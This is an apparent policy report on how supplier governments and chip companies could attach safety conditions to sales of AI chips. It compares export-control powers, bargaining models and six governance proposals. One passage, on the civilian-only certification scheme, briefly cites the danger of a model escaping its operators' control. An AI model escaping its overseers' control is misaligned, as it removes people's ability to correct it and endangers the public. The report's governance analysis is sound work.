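Other supplier countries have their own licensing laws. The Netherlands can add national export controls to those on the European Union's list for public security or human rights reasons, and it has required licences to export ASML's more advanced DUV machines since 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls the same year. South Korea requires licences to export strategic goods and separately restricts exports of key memory technology.

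Taiwan requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that exporters need permission to supply. Three months later it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's representative office there, then suspended the limits within days. The Taiwanese government can evidently use chip exports for purposes unrelated to weapons.

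These powers differ greatly when the target is a single buyer. Suppose that a Brazilian-owned cloud company orders B300s that TSMC has made and packaged in Taiwan, with South Korean memory:

| Government | Its hold on the chip | Could it stop this sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The chip leaves from its territory | Yes, by requiring and refusing an export permit |
| United States | American design, software and factory tools | Yes; the sale has needed an American licence since November 2026 |
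| South Korea | SK hynix or Samsung made the memory | Only by holding back the memory, or by making its buyer promise not to supply the Brazilian company |
| Netherlands | TSMC used ASML's machines | Not directly; it could hold back new machines and parts from TSMC |
| Japan | TSMC used Japanese wafers, chemicals and tools | Not directly; it could hold back further supplies from TSMC |

Only Taiwan and the United States can easily target the Brazilian company alone. If the Netherlands or Japan stopped supplying TSMC, they would hurt all of its customers. A Dutch cutoff would also take months or years to reduce output because TSMC already has its EUV machines. Neither country has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. They could make TSMC promise to refuse certain customers as a condition of receiving its next machine or shipment of chemicals, but they would then have to monitor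 sales in Taiwan.

The United States would keep its control even if a designer outside the country replaced Nvidia. Since November 2026, chips that an unapproved designer orders from a foreign foundry have needed an American licence whatever their destination, and Holland & Knight note that this immediately affects Israeli designers. Moving production would change more, because Taiwan could no longer stop the B300 at its border if TSMC both made and packaged the chip in Arizona.

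### Does American law cover rented chips?

BIS advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As WilmerHale explains, BIS reasoned that the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy.

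The November 2026 rule gets around the earlier advice by regulating the hardware. If a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, BIS counts the change of use as a "transfer", even though the chips have not moved. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

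BIS also claims that some of these rentals already needed a licence. The 2023 rules restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words as covering a data centre that rents most of its capacity to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

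The best evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access is its own support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. BIS's defenders can reply that agencies often support laws that merely remove doubt, and that ECRA expressly covers transfers within a foreign country. This reply is fairly convincing for a data centre built to serve a Chinese customer, but much less so for one that changes tenants years later. Because ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary court review, a judge may not settle the question until BIS tries to punish someone.

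Whether a change of use counts as a transfer will affect safety conditions, which also concern what happens to chips after delivery. If it counts, BIS could try to require a licence whenever an overseas data centre begins training a frontier model without approved tests. If it does not, BIS would need the buyer's agreement at the time of sale, a method it already uses in its January 2026 Federal Register rule on sales to China. Neither method covers a foreign developer that rents chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported them.

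### What could a chip company do alone?

Nvidia could put a safety condition in its sales contracts without government help. It has already told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, ABP Live reports, citing CNBC. That limit matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rules, so Nvidia is probably protecting itself from legal trouble. Another restriction, in place since 2017, is commercial. The licence for the software that runs Nvidia's gaming chips forbids most uses in data centres, which pushes customers towards more expensive products.

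A contract binds the buyer but usually not the next owner. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company gives up its patent rights in a product by selling it, even if the contract restricts resale. Nvidia could therefore sue a customer who broke a promise not to resell its chips, but it could not use its patents against whoever bought them from that customer.

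Software and servicing give a supplier some influence after the sale. Nvidia could refuse updates, technical support and replacement parts, although a cluster could keep running its existing software for a long time. ASML has more influence because its engineers work alongside its machines in customers' fabs, and Dylan notes that some repairs require skills learned only through experience.

Shareholders would probably tolerate a safety condition that cost Nvidia little. American courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed business decision in good faith, and Nvidia's directors could argue that safety tests protect the company from lawsuits, regulation and a disaster that would reduce demand for AI. They would find it much harder to defend losing a customer worth billions of dollars a year, and shareholders who disagreed could vote them out.

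Competition law gives a single company more freedom to refuse buyers than a group of companies acting together. In the United States a company may generally choose its customers, although a monopolist has less freedom. EU law places heavier duties on dominant companies, which may need an objective reason for refusing a buyer or offering it worse terms. An agreement between Nvidia, AMD and Google to refuse the same buyers would be legally riskier still. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an American engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

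A government order would greatly reduce the companies' legal risk, at least in the country that issued it. But buyers' governments have competition laws too. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, its regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

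### A worked bargain

Legal power lets a supplier make a threat, but the buyer still has to decide whether to give in. In a simple model, the buyer accepts a condition if complying costs less than losing the chips it cannot replace:

cost of refusal = yearly chip purchases × share the buyer cannot replace × years

A buyer might want $10 billion of chips a year for three years and be able to get 40 per cent of them elsewhere. Refusing the supplier's terms would then cost it $10 billion × 0.6 × 3 = $18 billion, so it would accept them if compliance cost $15 billion. If it could get 60 per cent elsewhere, refusing would cost only $12 billion, and it would refuse. The two costs are equal when it can get 50 per cent elsewhere.

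These figures are illustrative, and they are simplified in a way that favours the supplier. A buyer that goes without $18 billion of chips keeps the $18 billion, so it loses only the benefit it expected beyond the price. That benefit equals $18 billion only if each dollar spent on chips would have brought in $2. If each dollar would have brought in $1.50, refusal costs the buyer $9 billion, and it declines even when it can replace only 40 per cent.

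The cost of meeting the condition matters just as much. If the condition required only safety tests and reports costing $1 billion over the three years, the buyer in the original model would accept unless it could replace about 97 per cent of the chips. Delaying its best AI model by a year might cost the buyer many times more. Suppliers are therefore in a much better position to require testing than restraint, although a government may object even to cheap tests if it sees them as foreign interference.

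The supplier also loses power over time as the buyer develops alternatives. Suppose that the replaceable share grows from 20 per cent in the first year to 40 and then 60 per cent, while compliance costs $5 billion each year. Refusing for all three years still costs $18 billion, compared with $15 billion for complying, so the buyer accepts at the start. But refusing in the third year alone would cost $4 billion, compared with $5 billion for complying. If the buyer can prepare its alternatives while it complies, it does better by leaving the agreement after the second year.

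All this assumes that the buyer believes the threat. A buyer that doubts it will multiply the cost of losing supply by the chance that the supplier will stop selling. If losing supply would cost $18 billion and complying would cost $15 billion, the buyer accepts only if it puts that chance above 83 per cent (15 ÷ 18).

That judgement depends heavily on how much the supplier would lose in sales. Cutting off this buyer would cost it $30 billion in revenue over three years. If it normally keeps 70 per cent of revenue after production costs, it would lose $21 billion in profit. But if other customers took 90 per cent of the chips, the loss would fall to $2.1 billion. Threats are therefore most credible during a shortage, such as the present one in memory and EUV machines, and would become less credible if new factories produced a glut.

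A government may be readier than a company to carry out the threat, since the company bears most of the loss. A licence requirement also makes the threat easier to carry out, because the sale stays blocked until an official approves it. But governments also want their companies to sell. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it affirmed the United States' commitment to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology. It also said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that a buyer may have to guess which part of the government will prevail.

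### Why ASML gave the Netherlands so little leverage

ASML should be a good test of this model, since nobody can replace its EUV machines. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their countries' negotiations from 2022 to 2024, in which the United States wanted the Netherlands to restrict sales of DUV machines to China. If a chokepoint gives its owner leverage, the Dutch should have been able to resist, because American chip companies depended on ASML.

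The interviews suggest that the Dutch had little leverage over the United States. The Netherlands introduced controls that it would not have introduced then without American pressure, even though China came to account for 70 per cent of ASML's sales of the most advanced type of DUV machine in 2024. The United States could have forced the Netherlands to act sooner by using the foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table". The officials said that it held back mainly out of regard for its alliances, and none of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

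Dylan concludes that a smaller power has leverage over a larger one only if its product has no substitutes, losing the product would hurt the larger power more than the smaller one, and the smaller power can withstand whatever the larger one does in response. The Netherlands could not meet the last two conditions. ASML depends on a light source from San Diego, other American technology and a licence from the US Department of Energy, so a Dutch embargo could have shut down ASML's production.

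In the bargaining model, buyers stood to lose an enormous amount by refusing Dutch terms, but the chance that the Dutch would carry out a threat was close to zero, so the expected loss from refusing was also close to zero. The model explains the Dutch case quite well once the supplier's potential losses include retaliation as well as lost sales. It also explains why the Dutch gave way to the United States, since ASML could not replace its American suppliers and the United States could have imposed its rule with little loss to itself.

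The interviews are weaker evidence about what a real threat would have done, because the Netherlands never made one. Former American officials also have some reason to remember themselves as unafraid. The United States did restrict its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, which officials at the time called a "down payment" to win over allies. Dylan doubts this was a true concession, arguing that the United States would not have adopted those controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

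Whether a country can impose safety conditions on chip buyers depends heavily on who the buyers are. A Brazilian or Indonesian company has few ways to hurt the United States or Taiwan, so the Dutch experience doesn't suggest that it could resist them. But many of the largest buyers of Taiwanese-made AI chips are American companies that train frontier models. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would find it very hard to impose conditions on those companies against Washington's wishes.

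The interviews also support the model's prediction that leverage can weaken over time. Some American officials worried that if they used the foreign direct product rule against allies, foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, and the next threat would have less force.

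## What safety conditions have been proposed for chip buyers?

Since 2023, researchers have drafted at least six schemes that would use the supply of AI chips to make AI development safer or slower, and no government has adopted any of them. The schemes mix three aims: raising safety standards in friendly countries that import chips, such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates; denying chips to countries outside an agreement; and, in some cases, bargaining with a rival, in practice China, over how fast both sides develop AI.

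These aims call for different behaviour from a supplier. To raise standards, it has to keep selling to everyone who complies. To deny chips, it has to refuse sales no matter what the buyer promises. To bargain, it needs either sales it could still stop or, if it has already cut off a rival completely, a ban it is willing to lift.

### Certifying whole countries

The earliest of these schemes, proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Robert Trager and colleagues, would certify countries rather than AI companies. An International AI Organization would certify a country if its laws and regulators held AI developers to minimum standards. Certified countries could ban exports of AI chips to uncertified ones and imports of goods produced using those countries' AI. A country might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate.

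Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. If a country's regulator falls short of ICAO's standards, the United States stops that country's airlines from opening new routes to American airports. ICAO doesn't need the power to punish countries, because they want access to the American market. Certifying countries would also keep foreign inspectors out of AI companies' data centres. Any state, including China, could apply for a certificate.

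The scheme's main weakness is that it covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the standards by moving its most dangerous model into a military programme. Trager and colleagues left military AI out on purpose, since governments guard it much more closely and an agreement on civilian AI would be difficult enough. The treaty that established ICAO similarly exempts military aircraft. The exemption matters more for AI, since a model that escapes its operators' control is as dangerous in a military data centre as in a civilian one.

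Chips for Peace, O'Keefe's plan, would require states to regulate their own frontier developers or lose access to chips, and would also reward them for joining. Members would negotiate the safety standards through an international organisation and write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would inspect each member, and members would also assess one another. The common rules would not cover models with no dangerous abilities. An expelled country would lose access to chips, and perhaps also to large-scale cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models.

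The reward is a share in the benefits of frontier AI, especially for poorer members. It could take the form of subsidised models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. These benefits could change a buyer's decision. If complying costs a country $15 billion and going without chips costs it $9 billion, it will refuse the terms. Members-only benefits worth $7 billion would cut the net cost of complying to $8 billion, making it cheaper to join.

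O'Keefe warns that a member could collect shared chips or model weights and then leave. Suppliers could reduce this risk by sharing things they can stop providing, such as access to a model running in their own data centres. But recipients have good reason to prefer hardware that nobody else can switch off.

A harder problem is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material O'Keefe compares them to. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. His standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, which makes them easier to meet, but if a country failed to regulate its frontier developers, its hospitals and banks would lose access to new chips too.

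O'Keefe also leaves open whether China, or any country that isn't a democracy, could join. He expects the scheme would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further by adding inspections of companies and data centres. It proposes two linked institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the supplier states would promise not to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the safeguards. A country that later complied could start buying again.

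Belfield expects a developer that is refused chips to fall behind, because new generations soon outperform any chips it has stockpiled. He also expects little disruption to ordinary trade, since the most advanced AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

He would introduce the agreement in four stages:

1. Suppliers record the transfer and ownership of advanced AI chips in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
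2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chipmakers add hardware features that can confirm a chip's location or limit its use.
4. Supplier states withhold chips from countries that stay outside the international agency.

Only the last stage makes importers develop AI more safely. The earlier stages are security conditions, which governments might adopt anyway to stop smuggling. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because governments can take the early steps now and decide about safety later. But they could also build the entire tracking system and never use it to make AI safer.

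Belfield anticipates the complaint that the agreement would unfairly divide the world into countries that are allowed to have advanced AI and countries that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent it. He replies that critics should compare his scheme with the American export controls, which already affect the whole market and have bipartisan support. Unlike those controls, which shut China out, his agreement would give China a way to regain access.

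This reply works well for China but less well for most other importers. Buyers that need no licence today would face a new restriction under the agreement, and they would be better off only if the alternative were stricter American controls.

The agreement would offer China a way to regain access, but Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies alone. The obstacles he lists are the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. China could therefore be subject to safeguards it had no part in writing.

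### An order for 50,000 chips

Suppose a middle-income country with no frontier AI law wants 50,000 H100s for a national data centre. At peak speed, the chips would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which Belfield's extra duties would begin. Belfield doesn't say how many chips count as a "large quantity", but this order surely would.

Under the complete scheme, the government would have to do the following before delivery:

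- Pass a law that makes developers notify a regulator before any training run above the threshold and submit an assessment of its risks.
- Pass rules for testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft, and give the regulator power to stop a run or a release that breaks them.
- Accept the international agency's judgement on whether these laws meet its safeguards.
- Accept remote monitoring for undeclared training runs and spot checks for tampering with the chips.
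- Accept chips with built-in controls, which might limit how many can work together or disable them if permission lapses.
- Report who will own the chips and where they will be, and agree to report any later transfer.
- Set up a system for reporting large data centres, large computing jobs for foreign customers, and the results of safety tests.

Belfield expects the duties to develop over years, so an early version might require only the law and the registry. Even meeting all the duties would cost little compared with the chips. The order would cost $1.5 billion at an assumed $30,000 per chip, while a capable regulator might cost $20 million a year.

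Delay could be a bigger problem than expense. A parliament might take two years to pass the law, and the regulator would then have to hire people who understand frontier models. Suppliers could help by delivering the chips in instalments. A first batch of 5,000 would need almost eight months at peak speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would give the regulator some time to prepare while hospitals and companies started using the chips.

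Most of the law will have no effect in a country that only runs existing models, because nobody there will attempt a training run above the threshold. It would matter if a foreign developer rented the whole site to escape stricter rules at home. Belfield calls a country that invites such business a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. For most importers, then, the condition would improve safety mainly by stopping foreign developers from using the country to avoid stricter rules.

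Existing American rules would treat the same order differently. In November 2026, the United States added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its licensing list because of a high risk of diversion, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. A frontier AI law would do little to reduce that risk. If the country in this example were Indonesia, it could pass everything on Belfield's list and still not get its chips.

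### Limits on everyone's training

Two other proposals would limit how much training anyone may do, no matter how careful the developer is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would let governments stop training runs above a chosen size. Most of its authors are independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI.

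One proposal for export rules would create a global council, perhaps under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The council would decide which chips need approval, sort buyers into classes, and limit what each class may buy. National export agencies would then issue the licences. A buyer would have to explain what the chips were for, report on their use, and admit inspectors. Buyers who broke the rules could be fined, lose software updates and be banned from buying more chips.

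So even a buyer with an excellent safety record could reach its quota. The council might approve 10,000 of the 50,000 chips and refuse the rest because it wanted less computing power in the world.

The proposal also includes controls on chips after delivery. Under "offline licensing", each chip would have a budget of operations and would stop or slow down once it had used them up, until an authority renewed its licence. But answering customers' questions with a model uses up the budget, just as training one does. At full speed, the 50,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 23 days whatever they were used for. The authority would have to find out how the chips had been used before it could sensibly decide whether to renew their licences.

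Better algorithms are a serious problem for any fixed limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. If a new model matched an older one's abilities with a tenth of the computing power, the panel could lower the limit. This is reasonable for the first few revisions, but each one would bring smaller data centres under the rules, until the council was policing universities and ordinary businesses.

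The pause button proposal has no special rule for China. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want quotas on chip production and name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as places that might set them. If China stayed out, its chipmakers could expand while their competitors limited production. The quotas would then make those competitors lose market share faster, weakening chip controls.

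Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, propose an agreement that avoids this problem by making China a founder. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could check its use.

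Sixteen H100s would need about two years at peak speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could break the ban only very slowly. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example could reach it in less than six hours. An importer that joined could still run existing models on its chips, but only under supervision. A country that refused to join could face a chip embargo and sanctions, and a dangerous project there could face sabotage or military force as a last resort.

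The limit is very strict. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the MIRI limit. Both governments would have to give up a technology that many of their officials consider decisive for military and economic power. The MIRI researchers admit that the political will does not exist. They offer the draft as a plan to have ready in case leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone.

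### Using chip supply to bargain with China

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI, often known as "pacing". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the United States could bring China into a slowdown. They expect China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and they conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "trade throttling", meaning tighter limits on supply, to get China to accept a mutual deal.

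Throttling differs from the certification schemes because the United States would slow down too. The US and Chinese governments would have to negotiate the terms, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. A Chinese company that tested its models thoroughly would gain nothing if its government refused to slow down.

The strength of the threat depends on how much China would lose. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). If the United States stopped all of those sales and China replaced none of them, China would lose about a fifth of its new AI servers. That would hurt, but much less than losing a third in 2025.

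The 21 per cent figure probably understates China's dependence because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and foreign machines in Chinese chip factories. Suppliers could restrict both as well. The Korea Times reports that analysts consider Chinese retaliation a real possibility if the United States adds new restrictions.

Many Chinese commentators already regard American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who take that view. State media reveal more about Beijing's public position than about its private calculations, but outside observers describe a similar problem. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that China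 is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would limit China just as that advantage was becoming more useful.

In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China might agree to common tests or an emergency hotline much sooner than to a limit on its progress.

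Goldstein and Salib have a partial answer, because they insist on a mutual deal and accept that China won't agree to stay behind forever. But the threat to restrict chips makes their offer harder to trust, because a supplier that can restrict chips during negotiations can do so again after the deal. China therefore has good reason to build up its own production before it signs. The United States would need to make a commitment it couldn't easily break, such as delivering many chips in advance, but this would reduce its leverage.

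Recent American diplomacy has come close to offering China looser chip controls in return for slower AI development, but has not quite done so. During trade talks in September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American negotiators had taken export controls related to national security "off the table". The November rule on remote access came out hours before President Trump left for a summit in China. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the rule for months and planned to discuss testing standards and AI emergencies with Chinese officials on the same trip. The rule showed resolve and strengthened his position in those talks, but it was not an offer to loosen the controls.

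Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* presents the American choice as making deals with China or strictly enforcing the chip controls, with something in between as the most likely outcome. Trade throttling would need some of each, because the controls must be tight enough for China to want relief and Washington must be willing to grant it.

There may be less need for a deal than Goldstein and Salib assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for six months of extra testing, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from those models, so the gap might hardly change.

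ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States could require some safety measures at home without China's agreement, though the estimates are uncertain and delaying a release is a much milder step than slowing development. In that case, chip controls would serve mainly to protect the American lead, and the United States would not need to lift them in exchange for China's agreement.

The six proposals differ most in what they ask of the importer and where they place China:

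| Proposal | Who sets the standard | What an importer must do | Who certifies or checks | Cost of refusing | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | International AI Organization | Regulate civilian AI developers | The same organisation | No chips; bans on goods made with AI | May apply like any other state |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Member states | Regulate frontier developers; help deny chips to outsiders | International experts and other members | Expulsion and loss of chips | Undecided |
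| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | International AI Agency | Pass a frontier AI law; track chips; admit inspectors | The agency | No large chip orders until it complies | Probably outside at first |
| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Global council | Obtain a licence; stay within quotas and training limits | National export agencies and inspectors | No licence; fines; loss of updates | No special rule |
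| MIRI draft agreement | Coalition of states | Stop large training runs; put clusters in monitored sites | Coalition inspectors | Embargo and sanctions, possibly force | Leads with the United States |
| Trade throttling (Goldstein and Salib) | The United States and China, by negotiation | Slow frontier development if the United States does too | To be negotiated | Tighter chip supply | The intended partner and target |

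### When the supplier is also the leading developer

Conditions on importers would miss much of the danger if the supplier states built the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, and Google DeepMind belongs to one. A company in Texas can buy the same 50,000 chips from Taiwan without meeting any of the conditions on Belfield's list. A safety regime like this could bind Indonesia, which may never train a frontier model, while exempting American companies that already do.

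Belfield proposes that each supplier state regulate its own frontier developers, and stop companies that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of chips, before asking other countries to do the same. This would meet the objection if the United States took those domestic steps.

The United States has so far moved away from AI regulation. Belfield hoped to build on the 2023 executive order on large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Qi reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. If the proposed agency had existed then and applied its standards evenly, it would have struggled to certify the United States.

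Belfield also suggests a more ambitious arrangement, in which the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in a joint project supervised by the international agency. American companies would then have less reason to cut corners racing one another. But Washington would probably make the main decisions, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the project, so an importer that met every safeguard could still be unable to train a frontier model of its own.

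O'Keefe's scheme would bind the United States as a member, but he recognises that governments may be lenient with their national champions. They may be even less willing to restrain their own AI projects. He lists this among the unsolved problems. The threat of expulsion wouldn't help, because the other members couldn't realistically cut the United States off from chips that American companies design.

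The MIRI draft and the pause button answer the objection better, since their limits on training would apply to American companies too. But both require the United States to accept rules that would stop its most valuable companies from doing much of what they now do. Conditions on importers alone are politically easier for Washington because they don't restrict those companies.

Denying chips to China could also become an excuse for putting off rules at home. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, and should therefore keep their lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before a slowdown and getting no clear answer. Without one, American officials could keep tightening chip controls to make room for a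 slowdown and never decide they had enough room to start it.

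## What conditions have governments attached to chips so far?

Governments have attached plenty of conditions to AI chips, but none has published one that requires chip buyers to test their AI models, report accidents or do anything else to develop AI more safely. The United States has written nearly all of the existing conditions. Many are security conditions. Others are *commercial conditions*, which bring the supplier country money, investment or a better supply of chips, or *political conditions*, which depend on the policies or alliances of the buyer's government. Some serve more than one of these aims.

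### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have extended licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world and put countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, would have faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought almost none of these chips. Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, was in the middle tier.

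Each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through the end of 2027. Its government could double the quota by signing an agreement with the United States to align their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Small orders didn't count towards the quota, but exporters had to notify BIS before using this exception to ship 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), according to a summary on JD Supra.

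Large cloud companies could avoid the quotas by becoming "validated end users", approved in advance by BIS. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a single approval for sites around the world. In return, it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside those countries, and it had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile. It could also place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in India.

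The strict security conditions for validated end users also required them to guard their buildings, vet their staff and report on their chips. Their computer networks had to meet the standard the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data.

The rule would also have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS justified this partly by the danger that such models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. O'Keefe's proposal addresses a similar danger by having developers test for it, whereas BIS tried to keep the models away from untrustworthy users. Under the BIS rule, a French company could have bought as many chips as it wanted and released a model trained on them without testing it.

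BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Chip companies and allied governments had objected to the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. It stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026. Since no country reached a quota that BIS was enforcing, we can't tell whether middle-tier countries would have accepted the terms or looked for other suppliers.

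### Investment for chips in the Gulf

The Trump administration negotiated with buyers individually. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to develop a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The White House said that the UAE had promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and to prevent diversion.

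In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

The promise to invest in the United States is a commercial condition, and it may cost a rich buyer less than it seems to. Suppose a buyer spends $10 billion on a data centre at home and has to invest another $10 billion in American ones. The buyer still owns the American investment. If that investment earns 6 per cent a year instead of the 8 per cent available elsewhere, the condition costs the buyer $200 million a year. The UAE, whose state investment funds manage well over a trillion dollars, can easily afford that. Indonesia or Brazil might be unable to raise the $10 billion.

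An investment condition therefore favours wealthy buyers, who may be no more careful with AI than poorer ones. It also adds to the world's AI computing power, because each large data centre in the UAE comes with an American one of at least equal size.

The UAE's position improved again in July 2026, when it became the first Arab country in group A:5, the American list of the most trusted export partners, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the change opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence. This was a political reward for a partner, but it also removed BIS's usual opportunity to set terms.

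### H200s for China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the US government, according to Pillsbury. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review under strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

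One of these conditions limits volume:

exports of a chip to China and Macau ≤ 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures shipments to both countries in total processing performance (TPP) and counts American shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, or a third of the two countries' combined total. China could still train frontier models, since 500,000 H200s running at peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in little more than two days. The cap is a security condition because BIS intends it to stop China from overtaking the United States in computing power.

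Exporters must also show that their sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. BIS also describes this as a national security condition, but it is at least as much a commercial one, since it gives American buyers priority.

An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment before the chips leave the country. It measures the chips' TPP, the speed and size of their memory, and how fast they exchange data with other chips. This is the only outside testing that the American chip rules described here require, and it covers only the hardware.

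The rule requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military use and to give BIS a list of any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries. If a cloud company rents out the H200s, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

Read literally, the restriction on weights would stop those customers from publishing their models for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and other Chinese developers often do. That could make some models safer, since outsiders can remove the safeguards from published weights. But the customers could still offer the same models through their own websites without testing them. BIS wrote the restriction as part of its controls on who may use the chips, so any safety benefit would be incidental.

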